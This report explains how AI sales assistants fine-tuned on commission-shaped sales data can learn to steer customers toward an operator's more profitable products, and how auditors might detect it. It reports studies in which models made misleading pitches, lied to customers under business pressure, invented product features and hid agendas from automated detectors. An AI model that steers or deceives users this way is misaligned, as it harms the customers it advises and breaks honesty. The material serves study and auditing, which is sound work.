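# Detecting when an AI model has learned from sales data to favor its operator's more profitable products

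## What learned steering is and why it is hard to see

Learned steering is an AI model's tendency to recommend products because they make money for the company running it, in ways that leave the customer somewhat worse off. The model picks up this tendency in training, without anyone asking for it. It can arise wherever companies let models advise people on flights, insurance, software plans or savings, and the company may not know it is happening.

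Suppose an investment firm has an AI assistant on its website. A customer with $10,000 to invest for retirement asks for a fund that follows the broad stock market. Fund A is the firm's own and charges 0.90% a year. Fund B comes from an outside company and charges 0.10%. Both track the same index, holding the same shares in the same proportions, so they earn practically the same before fees. If the shares return 6% a year for twenty years, the money grows to about $26,800 in Fund A and $31,400 in Fund B. The assistant recommends Fund A, although its instructions don't mention what the firm earns and nothing it reads contains a profit figure.

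The firm is the operator, which deploys the model and earns from what people buy. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* also uses "operator" for businesses that build on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for model behavior, calls them developers. The customer is the user. Margin is what the operator earns on a product, including fees and commissions, after costs. The firm keeps whatever remains of Fund A's 0.90% after running the fund, and it earns little or nothing on Fund B.

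A language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's output resembles a set of examples or earns a high score. An operator usually takes a model that already handles general text (the base model) and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of the operator's own material, such as advisers' old chats or records of who bought what. Sometimes the score is based on whether the customer buys. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses purchases as the reward and reports better recommendations than the base model's. If the operator's human advisers mostly sold Fund A, most of the successful answers in its records will be ones that recommend Fund A.

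### Instructed steering leaves a text to find

An operator can also tell the model what to sell, which is instructed steering. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt (the operator's text that precedes every conversation) suggesting that they prioritize certain airlines that paid commission. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Some instructed steering is ordinary business practice. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a store's assistant follows the store's instructions to redirect questions about competitors to the store's own products, and OpenAI marks the answer as compliant.

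An auditor can find the cause of instructed steering by reading the prompt or the ranking rule behind it. Learned steering leaves no such instruction to read, and the preference for Fund A remains even when the prompt is deleted. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives an idea of how training alone can produce steering. When models were trained to win simulated sales contests, a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

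Written rules for models don't fully address the problem either. The *Model Spec* forbids a model to adopt goals that don't follow from its instructions, including revenue for OpenAI or other model providers. In its example, a user short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should not push them to pay. This rule states an aim, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match the document. The rule is also about goals, and the assistant that recommends Fund A may not have a goal at all.

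### A pattern or an objective

If the assistant learned its preference from the firm's records, it may have learned to repeat the firm's brand name, or phrases typical of its in-house products, because they appeared often in the answers that training rewarded. Those products are also the profitable ones, so the brand name is a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about margin although margin itself is absent. Such a model would keep recommending Fund A even if the firm stopped earning money from it.

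The model may instead have learned an objective, meaning that it internally represents what the firm stands to gain and selects answers that increase it. If the firm launched Fund C after training, with a new name and a fee of 1.20%, a preference tied to the name "Fund A" would not carry over to it. A model with the objective would switch to Fund C once it had enough information to work out which fund pays the firm more.

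The two models could give identical answers on the firm's past records. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about AI motivations in general. A patchwork of proxies fitted to the training situations (a "kludge", in the post's term) and a coherent aim can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior in new situations. The post is an argument and reports no experiment, and it is mainly concerned with AI systems that seek power, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to funds.

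It can be hard to tell whether a model is responding to the firm's gain or following a learned pattern. A broad pattern, such as "prefer whatever this firm issues", would also favor Fund C, so a recommendation of Fund C doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test uses the same Fund A but adds a note that the firm no longer receives the fee. If the preference weakens, something in the model responds to the firm's gain, but if it remains, a pattern is the more likely explanation.

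*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested which brands 102 models named and which they recommended in 42 categories. When asked which AI assistant to use, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other labs' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. A model trying to increase its maker's income would be unlikely to do that, so the bias toward Claude looks more like a habit attached to one name. These were general-purpose models answering very short questions, though, and a model fine-tuned for months on sales results might behave differently.

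The distinction changes what an auditor should look for. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. A probe for margin could find something in a model that has the objective. A model that has only learned to favor Fund A by name may contain nothing about margin to find, yet it still steers users to Fund A, so an empty result doesn't rule out steering. The two cases may also need different repairs. Rebalancing the records so that Fund A no longer dominates the rewarded answers could plausibly remove a habit tied to the name. If the model has the objective, the same fix might stop it from favoring Fund A but not Fund C, because it can still infer from the fee or the issuer's name which fund is more profitable for the operator.

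The pattern doesn't have to be visible in the training data either. Parikh traced the brand preferences of three openly published models through their stages of training. In all three, the preference shifted when the model was trained on pairs of answers to learn which was better. In one set of 260,000 such pairs, a search of requests for advice in the relevant categories found only three times when the better answer included the brand the model later favored.

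### Why a correlation with margin proves little

Comparing what the assistant recommends with what each product earns may not reveal steering, because the correlation with margin can look the same whether or not the recommendations suit the customers. Suppose the assistant recommends in-house products, which have higher margins, in 70 of 100 conversations. Those products may suit 70 of the 100 customers, since a more expensive product can be better if it includes, for example, a guarantee or a human adviser by phone. If they suit only 40, the other 30 recommendations need explaining.

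Ordinary brand preference can also produce the correlation. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models sets of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. If famous brands carry higher margins in some market, a model that has had no access to the operator's records will still favor high-margin products there. Asking the base model the same questions reveals this preference.

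However, the preference was easy to overcome. An invented brand needed a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star, or a price about 7% lower, to win half its contests. Fund B's fee is 89% lower than Fund A's, so if models choose funds in roughly the way they choose moisturizer, ordinary brand preference would not be enough to explain a steady recommendation of Fund A. That comparison may not hold, and the models differed a good deal in how easily they switched.

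Price alone is not an adequate measure of harm either. The economics outlet ProMarket describes an experiment in which shoppers who took advice from ChatGPT spent more without getting higher-quality products. This doesn't establish that the extra money reached the chatbot's operator, or that the operator's interest contributed to the higher spending.

When the cheapest product is the right one, every mistake raises the operator's income. An assistant that chose between the funds by tossing a coin would put half its users into Fund A and would look biased toward profitable products. To tell bias from incompetence, evaluators also need cases where the more expensive product is the right one. A model that steers users will wrongly recommend the expensive product at a higher rate than it wrongly recommends the cheap one.

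### The suitability benchmark

All of this requires a suitability benchmark, which is an independent statement of which product serves a given user best. For Fund A and Fund B, the benchmark is nearly trivial: Fund B is better because it tracks the same index for a lower fee. But a user who already owns Fund A might owe tax on selling it, and another user's pension plan might not offer Fund B. The benchmark has to account for such facts before anyone can call a recommendation wrong.

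Most advice is harder to judge. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) write that a suitable investment recommendation must reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash. They add that reasonable advisers will disagree on the exact portfolio, since the best one depends on contested assumptions about future returns.

The firm's compliance staff, a regulator or a panel of outside professionals could write the benchmark. The compliance staff know the products, but they work for the firm whose model is being examined. A regulator could build on the suitability duties that advisers already have in law. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, suggests how a panel could work. Experts scored the advice against written criteria for compliance, accuracy and personalization, and the team settled their disagreements. An AI judge using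 the same criteria came fairly close to the experts, at 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

AI judges are cheap, so auditors will want to use them. In a pilot for *Fund2Persona* (2026), fifteen people, five of them finance professionals, agreed with AI judges 78.7% of the time on which of two pieces of personal financial advice was better, against 50% by chance. Random disagreement of that size averages out over enough cases, but a preference shared by the judge and the model under test does not. Parikh found that after training on answers GPT-4o had rated, Tulu 3, one of the open models, had moved 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. A benchmark from an AI judge could share the bias of the model under test and so hide it.

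Where experts disagree, the benchmark should be a set of acceptable products. But a model that always chose the most profitable product in that set would pass every individual check and still be steering users. One way to avoid this problem is to focus on pairs like Fund A and Fund B, where one product is cheaper and at least as good in every other way that matters to the user, so no reasonable expert would defend choosing the other.

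Ross and Lo sent 1,000 invented client profiles to four OpenAI models and measured which facts about the client drove the advice, without defining a right answer. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance alone accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight, which is a defect whatever the ideal portfolio may be. The same approach could show that the issuer's name drives a recommendation more than the client's needs do, but it could not measure how much the client lost.

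### Users mostly do not notice

Customers may not notice bad advice or complain about it, because they see only the product they bought. The owner of Fund A watches it rise with the market and has no particular reason to look up Fund B. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in its mathematical model of competing recommenders, where the user learns the true value of each item they choose and nothing about the ones they passed over.

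The best direct evidence comes from a Princeton study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, toward which books.

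| Shopping arrangement | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

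Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most participants scored zero because they noticed none. Only 22.3% reported bias with the persuading chatbot, and 14.6% with the concealing one. Those who noticed the open persuasion named the right books about 80% of the time.

The chatbots' methods help to explain this. They praised the sponsored books, but the habits most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary these habits experimentally. A model using the same methods on the two funds would write a warm paragraph about Fund A and one dull sentence about Fund B with a remark about outside providers, all of which could be true.

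Salvi and colleagues studied instructed steering, so their figures measure how well people notice steering, not how often training produces it. Learned steering may well be subtler than instructed steering, which would put detection nearer the bottom of the range they found. On the other hand, steering may be easier to notice with funds, whose published fees can be compared, than with novels, where recommendations are a matter of taste. Labels did not reduce sponsored choices by a statistically significant amount, and with learned steering the operator may not know that there is anything to label. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which 179 people did everyday online tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped in undisclosed ads, or one that labeled them. It concludes that people probably wouldn't notice ads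 in a chatbot's responses.

Automating the review of transcripts does not make detection easy. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested automated detectors on models with hidden agendas, which, according to the study, can emerge unintentionally as well as by design. Methods that did well in an artificially easy setting, where the agenda showed openly in a single reply, performed far worse under open-ended conditions. Neither more capable models nor reasoning models closed the gap.

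## How past sales teach a model to favor profitable products

The assistant learns its preference for Fund A from the firm's records. As an invented example, suppose the firm has data on 10,000 past clients, all of whom wanted a fund that follows the broad stock market. Its human advisers earned a commission on Fund A and none on Fund B. They recommended Fund A to 7,000 clients, of whom 60% (4,200) bought it, and Fund B to 3,000, of whom 50% (1,500) bought it. The purchase rates differ only because the advisers followed up on Fund A with more calls and reminders.

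The firm now fine-tunes an assistant on this data. Each record contains the client's request, the fund the adviser recommended, whether the client bought it, and what the client's money earned after fees. The records have no column for margin or commission. What the assistant learns depends on which column the firm uses as the training target.

| Training target | What the records show | What the model recommends |
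|---|---|---|
| The adviser's recommendation | Fund A in 7,000 of 10,000 cases | Fund A about 70% of the time |
| A purchase | 60% bought Fund A when advised to, 50% bought Fund B | Fund A to everyone |
| The client's return after fees | Fund B ahead by about 0.8 percentage points a year | Fund B to everyone |

The model trained on purchases serves clients worse than the advisers did, because it recommends the cheaper fund to nobody, while the advisers still sent 3,000 people to it.

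Only the model trained on returns serves the clients, and it is the hardest to build. A firm knows within days whether a client bought, but on $10,000 the two funds differ by only about $85 after the first year. The firm would also have to compare the funds over the same dates. Otherwise, if advisers sold most of Fund A just before the market rose, the firm could wrongly credit the fund for its buyers' higher returns.

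### Copying the advisers

A language model that learns from example conversations adjusts its probabilities to match them. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the adviser actually wrote. If nothing in the requests separates the two groups of clients, and the model names Fund A with probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

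This is smallest when q is 0.7. The model therefore reproduces the split that the commission created, without any information about the commission. (The US securities regulator warned about copied business practices in a rule that it proposed and later withdrew.)

The model will recommend Fund A 70% of the time only if it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. For consistency, operators often set a model to always give its most likely answer. It would then recommend Fund A in every conversation, even though the advisers did so only 70% of the time.

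Real clients also differ, and the model can learn which differences the advisers responded to. If advisers mentioned Fund B mainly to clients who asked about fees, the model will tend to do the same. Fund A's overall share could stay at 70% while clients who don't ask about fees hear about Fund A almost every time.

The firm might train the model to copy only the conversations that ended in a sale, assuming those were the good ones. Fund A accounts for 4,200 of the 5,700 sales, so this filter alone raises Fund A's share of the conversations the model copies from 70% to 74%.

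Companies already train sales assistants in roughly this way. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, an agent from the author's own company that learned from 4.6 million real commercial conversations. Javo first learned to write the seller's next message, then trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages taken from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, training favored the message that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. On a public sales benchmark scored from 0 to 10, the base model got 5.73, the model trained only to copy sellers got 6.51, and the fully trained model got 7.01. If some of those sellers favored products that earned them more, their messages would carry that preference into the training data, and the second stage would keep whatever part of it helped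 to close sales.

### When a purchase counts as success

The second model in the table rests on an assumption that is common in the industry, which is that people buy what suits them. The shopping agent in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, a project of the Chinese retailer JD.com and Renmin University, is a clear case. The researchers keep the sessions that ended in a purchase and reward the agent for ranking the purchased item high in its list of recommendations. With one purchased item, the reward works out as

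reward = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

for the top ten places, and zero below them. First place earns 1 and second place earns 0.63.

If the investment firm used this reward, the data would exclude the 4,300 clients who bought nothing. Among the 5,700 buyers, a model that always lists Fund A first and Fund B second would receive an average reward of 0.90. The reverse order would receive 0.73, so training would teach the model to list Fund A first.

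The model would favor Fund A even if clients liked Fund B better. Suppose the purchase rates were reversed, so that 60% of clients bought Fund B when an adviser recommended it and 50% bought Fund A. Fund A would still have 3,500 sales to Fund B's 1,800, because advisers recommended it to more than twice as many people, and listing it first would still earn more. Researchers who study recommender systems call this exposure bias. People can buy only what someone shows them, so a product that staff rarely mention looks unpopular in the sales data.

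Training the model on purchase rates instead of purchase counts fixes that problem. With the reversed figures, it would correctly pick the fund that clients were more willing to buy. But in the original records the rates are misleading too, because they reflect both each fund's appeal and the effort put into selling it. If the firm had logged every call, it could compare clients who got the same number of calls, and the gap between 60% and 50% might disappear. But it probably has no record of how warmly advisers spoke. The reliable solution is an experiment that randomly assigns which fund the adviser recommends and gives both funds the same follow-up, though it would reveal nothing about a third fund that nobody offered.

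JD.com's agent has a second stage of training, in which it learns from what users say during the chat, such as complaints that a product breaks a requirement they had already given. This could correct some bad recommendations. If a client says "that fee is too high", the training would push the model away from Fund A, but a client who has never heard of Fund B has less reason to complain about the fee.

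### Deleting the margin field changes little

Removing every field on profit and commission before training doesn't remove the influence of margin, because the model learns to predict sales that margin has already affected. The 10,000 records had no such fields, but margin still affected the sales they recorded. Fund A's high margin paid for the commission, the commission made advisers work harder to sell the fund, and their extra work produced more sales.

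Proxies such as the fund's name also remain. If the engineer removes the names, the model can use the issuer, the product code or the fee. Removing the fee is a problem because it is the fact the client most needs the model to take into account. Without it, the model would have no basis for recommending Fund B.

An imperfect proxy for margin can still be profitable for the operator. Suppose a retailer sells 100 products, half of them with high margins, and its house brand appears on 45 of the high-margin products and 5 of the others. A model that has learned to favor the brand will pick a high-margin product about nine times in ten. An auditor can use the five low-margin house-brand products to check whether the model favors the brand or margin itself, since a model that tracked margin would pass over them.

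### When the model's own sales become training data

Once the assistant is in use, its conversations become the next batch of training records. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes the resulting problem, in which the new model learns from choices that an earlier model's recommendations had already shaped.

Suppose the firm retrains each year on that year's successful sales, and let s be the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends Fund A. If 60% and 50% of clients still buy the two funds, the share after retraining is

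new s = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

Each round multiplies the odds of Fund A over Fund B by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Fund A's share rises from 70% to 74% after one round, 80% after three and about 94% after ten, although nobody at the firm has changed anything.

The share will keep rising only if the gap in purchase rates lasts, and it may not. The gap came from human advisers who persistently pursued one kind of sale. If the assistant treats both funds alike, clients may start buying them at the same rate, and the share would stop rising. It would not fall, though, so the advisers' preference would remain in the model at the level it had reached. If the assistant has also copied the advisers' persistence, the gap will last and the share will keep rising.

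If a model recommends Fund A to everyone, its new records contain no recommendations of Fund B, so the old estimate that 50% of clients would buy Fund B never gets corrected. To test that estimate, the firm would have to offer Fund B to some clients.

Simulations support the general pattern. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modeled an online shop that periodically retrained its recommender on purchases it had influenced. With most types of recommender, sales became more concentrated on a small set of items, even though individual shoppers bought a wider range. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) tested three algorithms on movie data and found that the loop generally affected users from the minority group more strongly. The 2017 study also found that the losses were uneven and that some users were nudged toward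 choices that suited them less.

These studies are about popularity, and none of the effects they describe requires a profit motive. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reports that popular items became more popular in simulations. If the firm's best seller had been the cheap fund, the same loop would have moved clients toward it. The loop helps the operator when early sales already favor high-margin products, which is likely wherever staff earn commission.

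### Weighting by profit on purpose

An operator that wants to sell profitable products has a much more direct method, which is to calculate the expected revenue of each recommendation:

expected revenue = probability of purchase × margin

Suppose the firm keeps $70 a year from a $10,000 holding in Fund A and $5 from one in Fund B. If 60% of clients buy Fund A when it is recommended and 50% buy Fund B, each recommendation of Fund A earns the firm an average of $42 a year (0.6 × $70), and each recommendation of Fund B earns $2.50 (0.5 × $5). The formula picks Fund A, as the model trained on purchases did. If the share buying Fund B rose to 90%, the model trained on purchases would switch to Fund B once it had learned from the new data, but the formula would still pick Fund A because recommending Fund B would earn only $4.50 (0.9 × $5).

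Researchers have studied such "profit-aware" recommenders for years. *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009) adjusts an ordinary recommender's output toward profitable items, while limiting how far the new list may depart from the original. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Adomavicius (2017) simulated the trade-off between profit and accuracy. They gave each film in a large ratings dataset a random profit averaging $2, then re-ranked each user's recommendations by profit, allowing only films with a predicted rating above a threshold. With a threshold of 4.5 out of 5, average profit rose by about 50% and accuracy barely fell. At 4.0, profit rose by more than 80% and accuracy fell by less than 10%.

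Those figures assume that every user buys something. When the researchers made purchases less likely as the predicted rating dropped, profit was highest at a threshold of about 4.5 and fell at lower thresholds. A seller that maximizes profit therefore has some reason to keep its recommendations relevant. That protects users from products they would reject, but it does little for the buyer of Fund A, who is willing to buy it.

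Users may not object either. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a review of research on recommenders that serve several parties, reports two studies in which recommendations that took profit into account raised average revenue with no significant loss of satisfaction.

Deliberately weighting recommendations toward profitable products is instructed steering, and an auditor can find it by reading the code. A profit reward used in training is just as easy to find. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a language model to sell several products to several buyers and rewarded it for the seller's total gain. The model learned to work out how much each buyer would pay and to match products to the buyers who valued them most, although the reward contained no rule about matching. General-purpose models, some more than thirty times larger, tended to agree to low-margin deals early and earned less for the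 seller.

### Rewards for sales and ratings

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. Unlike a model that only copies advisers, it can arrive at sales methods that no adviser ever used. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training recommendation agents this way, with rewards such as completed sales, user satisfaction and following operating guidelines.

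Whether customer satisfaction is a safer reward than sales depends on when customers are asked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to help customers choose among three products whose details only the assistant could see. One version learned from ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the chat, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out more about what they had bought. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

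People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the chat, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchase met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. With the first assistant, 64% regretted the purchase, compared with 23% with the second. A separate score measured how well each choice served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and a suitable product scored lower the more it cost compared with the cheapest suitable one. The average was −0.16 for the first assistant and 0.43 for the second.

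The first assistant had learned to make products sound better than they were. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, and an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three products had it when none did. The experiment involved no operator and no profit margins. But a shop makes a sale even when the customer buys the wrong thing, so a model trained to please people in the moment can raise sales without being rewarded for selling.

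Delayed ratings would help less with the two funds. A shopper soon finds out that a screen isn't 8K, but the owner of Fund A would probably still rate the advice highly after a year, unless the firm showed what Fund B had earned over the same period.

### Experiments on sales training and lying

Several experiments have tested whether this kind of training makes language models dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Each model wrote two sales pitches per product, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. GPT-4o checked the pitches for a new set of products against the product descriptions.

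The 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing mentioned earlier are both for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Training on winning pitches alone raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Training with text feedback raised sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Sales were measured in contests against the untrained model, so a 5.9% gain means a win rate of 55.9% instead of 50%. The researchers ran everything twice, once with customers who had short biographies and once with customers described only by facts such as age and income. The results for text feedback are below.

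| Model and simulated customers | Contests won after training | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, demographic facts | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, biographies | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, demographic facts | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The changes are small in absolute terms. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o scored the pitches three times, and the trained and untrained models had the same rate in two of those rounds. The second row is better evidence, since all three scores for the trained model were higher than all three for the untrained one. Training to sell sometimes made these models less truthful, but gains in sales and rises in deception didn't reliably go together. Qwen's largest gain in sales came with almost no extra deception, and its sales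 barely improved in the case where deception had its largest relative rise.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the conversations that simulated users of an AI therapist scored highest. Some of these users were biased and could give unethical answers good scores. On a separate test of deception, the model behaved deceptively in 26.9% of cases before this training. The rate was 27.9% after training with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users and 28.8% with 20%. The paper presents the result at 10% as a warning that a small minority can corrupt a model. The drop at 20% makes that hard to accept, because a real effect should not shrink when the minority doubles. The rise is clearer with larger shares of biased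 users, with deception in 33.5% of cases when half were biased and 36.5% when all were.

The same paper mixed a small amount of wrong medical advice into ordinary training data. When 1% of the examples were bad, one model's honesty score fell by 25% compared with the untrained model, and another's fell by 8%. Sales records could contain a similar share of dishonest conversations without anyone noticing. However, both results are about lying in general, and neither study involved selling products.

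### A benchmark where company-favoring training did not increase lying

The most careful test found no clear effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases in eight domains, including refunds, health-insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to something, such as a refund to their card. The other 48, in which the company is right to refuse, test whether a model and the judge can tell the difference.

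Before each conversation, the model under test answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. Only cases it gets right count toward the results, so a later false statement is unlikely to be a simple mistake. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three prompts: an instruction to follow the policy accurately, a description of pressure to save the company money, or an order to deny the claim and invent a reason. An AI judge looks for false statements and must quote each one from the transcript.

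Across 18 models, lying averaged about 24 to 25% under business pressure and 69% under orders to lie. It was at most 2.1% with the accurate-policy prompt, for the 16 models with reported figures. The averages hide large differences. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lied in almost no cases under pressure, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. Customers who started out trusting the company did not hear more lies, but the lies worked on them far more often. Among the 11 models that lied most, the success rate under business pressure rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. (A small pilot also looked at two models' internal activity.)

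The word "incentive" understates the pressure prompt, which in the refund cases instructs the model to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". The prompt doesn't mention lying, but it states the outcome the company wants. The 18-model results therefore show how models behave when their instructions favor the operator, while the evidence on learned behavior comes from the training experiments.

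Researchers took Llama-3.1-8B, which already lied in about half the cases under pressure, and rewarded it for reaching the outcome the company preferred. They tried three training methods, and with two of them they also tested rewarding the lies themselves. Lying changed by between 0 and 8 percentage points, and in every case the margin of error included zero. The only clear change in how often the model lied came from training in the other direction. With one of the methods, rewarding the model for giving customers what they were owed cut lying from 51% to 40%.

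KnownLieBench and *Moloch's Bargain* both fine-tuned the same Llama model using adapters (small sets of added weights) of the same size, so adapter size can't explain why their results differ. The number of successful examples may matter more. Only 10% of the untrained model's attempts ended in the company's preferred outcome, compared with 49% that ended in the customer's, so the company-favoring training had far fewer examples to learn from. The KnownLieBench researchers trained only adapters, and they warn that other kinds of training might increase lying.

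The results probably differ mainly because the KnownLieBench training results are imprecise, with margins of error of about 8 points either way. The rises in *Moloch's Bargain* were around one point or less, which is too small to detect with those margins. A 14% relative increase could also go undetected, because on a starting rate of 51% it would be about 7 points, which is inside the margin of error for all three methods. The two studies therefore don't really contradict each other, and together they suggest that short training runs for the company's benefit have at most a modest effect on outright lying.

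The larger problem for detecting learned steering is that both studies count lies. Each pitch in *Moloch's Bargain* is about a single product, so the model never chooses which one to recommend. In KnownLieBench, the judge won't record a lie if a model fails to mention a refund but says nothing false. An assistant that recommended Fund A to every client and described it accurately would get a perfect score on both tests.

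Sales training can change what people buy without making a model less truthful. In a trial on 100 websites, Tannenbaum randomly assigned visitors to Javo or to an agent running on GPT-5.2 with the same tools and interface. Visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% for the other agent, and the rate of returned orders was about the same as on sites with no agent.

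Javo's training included 34,000 examples of keeping to the rules, such as not inventing discounts or product claims. A version trained without them scored slightly higher on the sales benchmark (7.13 instead of 7.01) but much lower on a test of following store policy (58% instead of 73%). None of the rules the paper lists covers which product to recommend when several would suit the customer. The trial results don't include profit margins either, so a shift toward each shop's more profitable products could account for some of the extra revenue without appearing in any of the safety figures.

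## Checking the training data and retraining without the revenue signal

Someone with the firm's training records can look for what taught the assistant to prefer Fund A, remove it, and check whether a retrained model still has the preference. In practice, that person will work for the firm, a contractor or a regulator, because firms rarely publish their client records.

### Whose decisions the records hold

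For each record, the auditor needs to know who made the recommendation, how the firm paid that person at the time, and which products the person could have offered. Sales records often omit some of this, so the auditor has to match them with payroll files and old product lists. The auditor also needs to look beyond commission to bonuses, sales contests and branch targets, because an adviser on a flat salary may still have a manager who needs to sell Fund A.

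Differences in how the firm pays its advisers are useful evidence. To change the earlier example slightly, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 clients spoke to salaried advisers, who recommended Fund A to 800 of them (40%). The commissioned advisers recommended it to 6,200 of the other 8,000 (about 78%). All the clients wanted the same kind of fund, so pay is the most likely reason for the gap, though the two groups of advisers may also have had different training. If the firm ever changed its commission, the auditor can compare the same advisers' recommendations before and after the change.

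Product lists also matter, because Fund B may have been added only halfway through the period. The earlier records would then push a model toward Fund A even though no adviser had passed over a cheaper fund.

Training data often combines several sources, and one source can carry an unintended pattern. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Tulu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

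### Testing the records for leakage

Once the auditor knows where the records came from, the auditor measures how much information about margin they contain. For the inputs, the auditor trains a simple classifier to predict whether each product has a high margin, using the text the model will read about it. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor can remove one field at a time to see which ones predict margin.

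The other part covers the training target, where the auditor has to account for suitability. One way is to collect cases where the suitability benchmark rates two products as equally good for the client but one earns the firm more. A second classifier is given only the adviser's recommendation, with the product names hidden, and predicts which product has the higher margin. If margin played no part in the advice, the classifier will be right about half the time. If advisers chose the higher-margin product in 650 of 1,000 cases, it can be right 65% of the time.

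Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, developed this kind of test for gender bias in image recognition. They call the classifier's success rate on the original labels dataset leakage, and its success rate on the trained model's outputs model leakage. The difference is bias amplification:

amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage

If the assistant picked the higher-margin product in 800 of the 1,000 cases, amplification would be 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues first add random errors to the original labels to make them as inaccurate as the model's outputs, because errors alone reduce leakage.

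Their main result is that a model can still learn gender cues after its training data has been balanced. In a set of photographs labeled with objects, a classifier could guess a person's gender from the labels 68% of the time. After the researchers balanced the data so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, this fell to 53%, close to chance. But when the classifier guessed from the trained model's predictions instead, its accuracy only fell from 70% to 63%. They suggest the model still relied on things in the pictures that nobody had labeled, such as children, who appeared more often with women. Similarly, even if the firm's records contained equal numbers of Fund A and Fund B conversations, the advisers could have described one fund more warmly than the other.

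*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that image models amplified bias mainly when group membership was easier to recognize than the right answer. The same could happen in financial advice, where an issuer's name is much easier to recognize than a suitable product.

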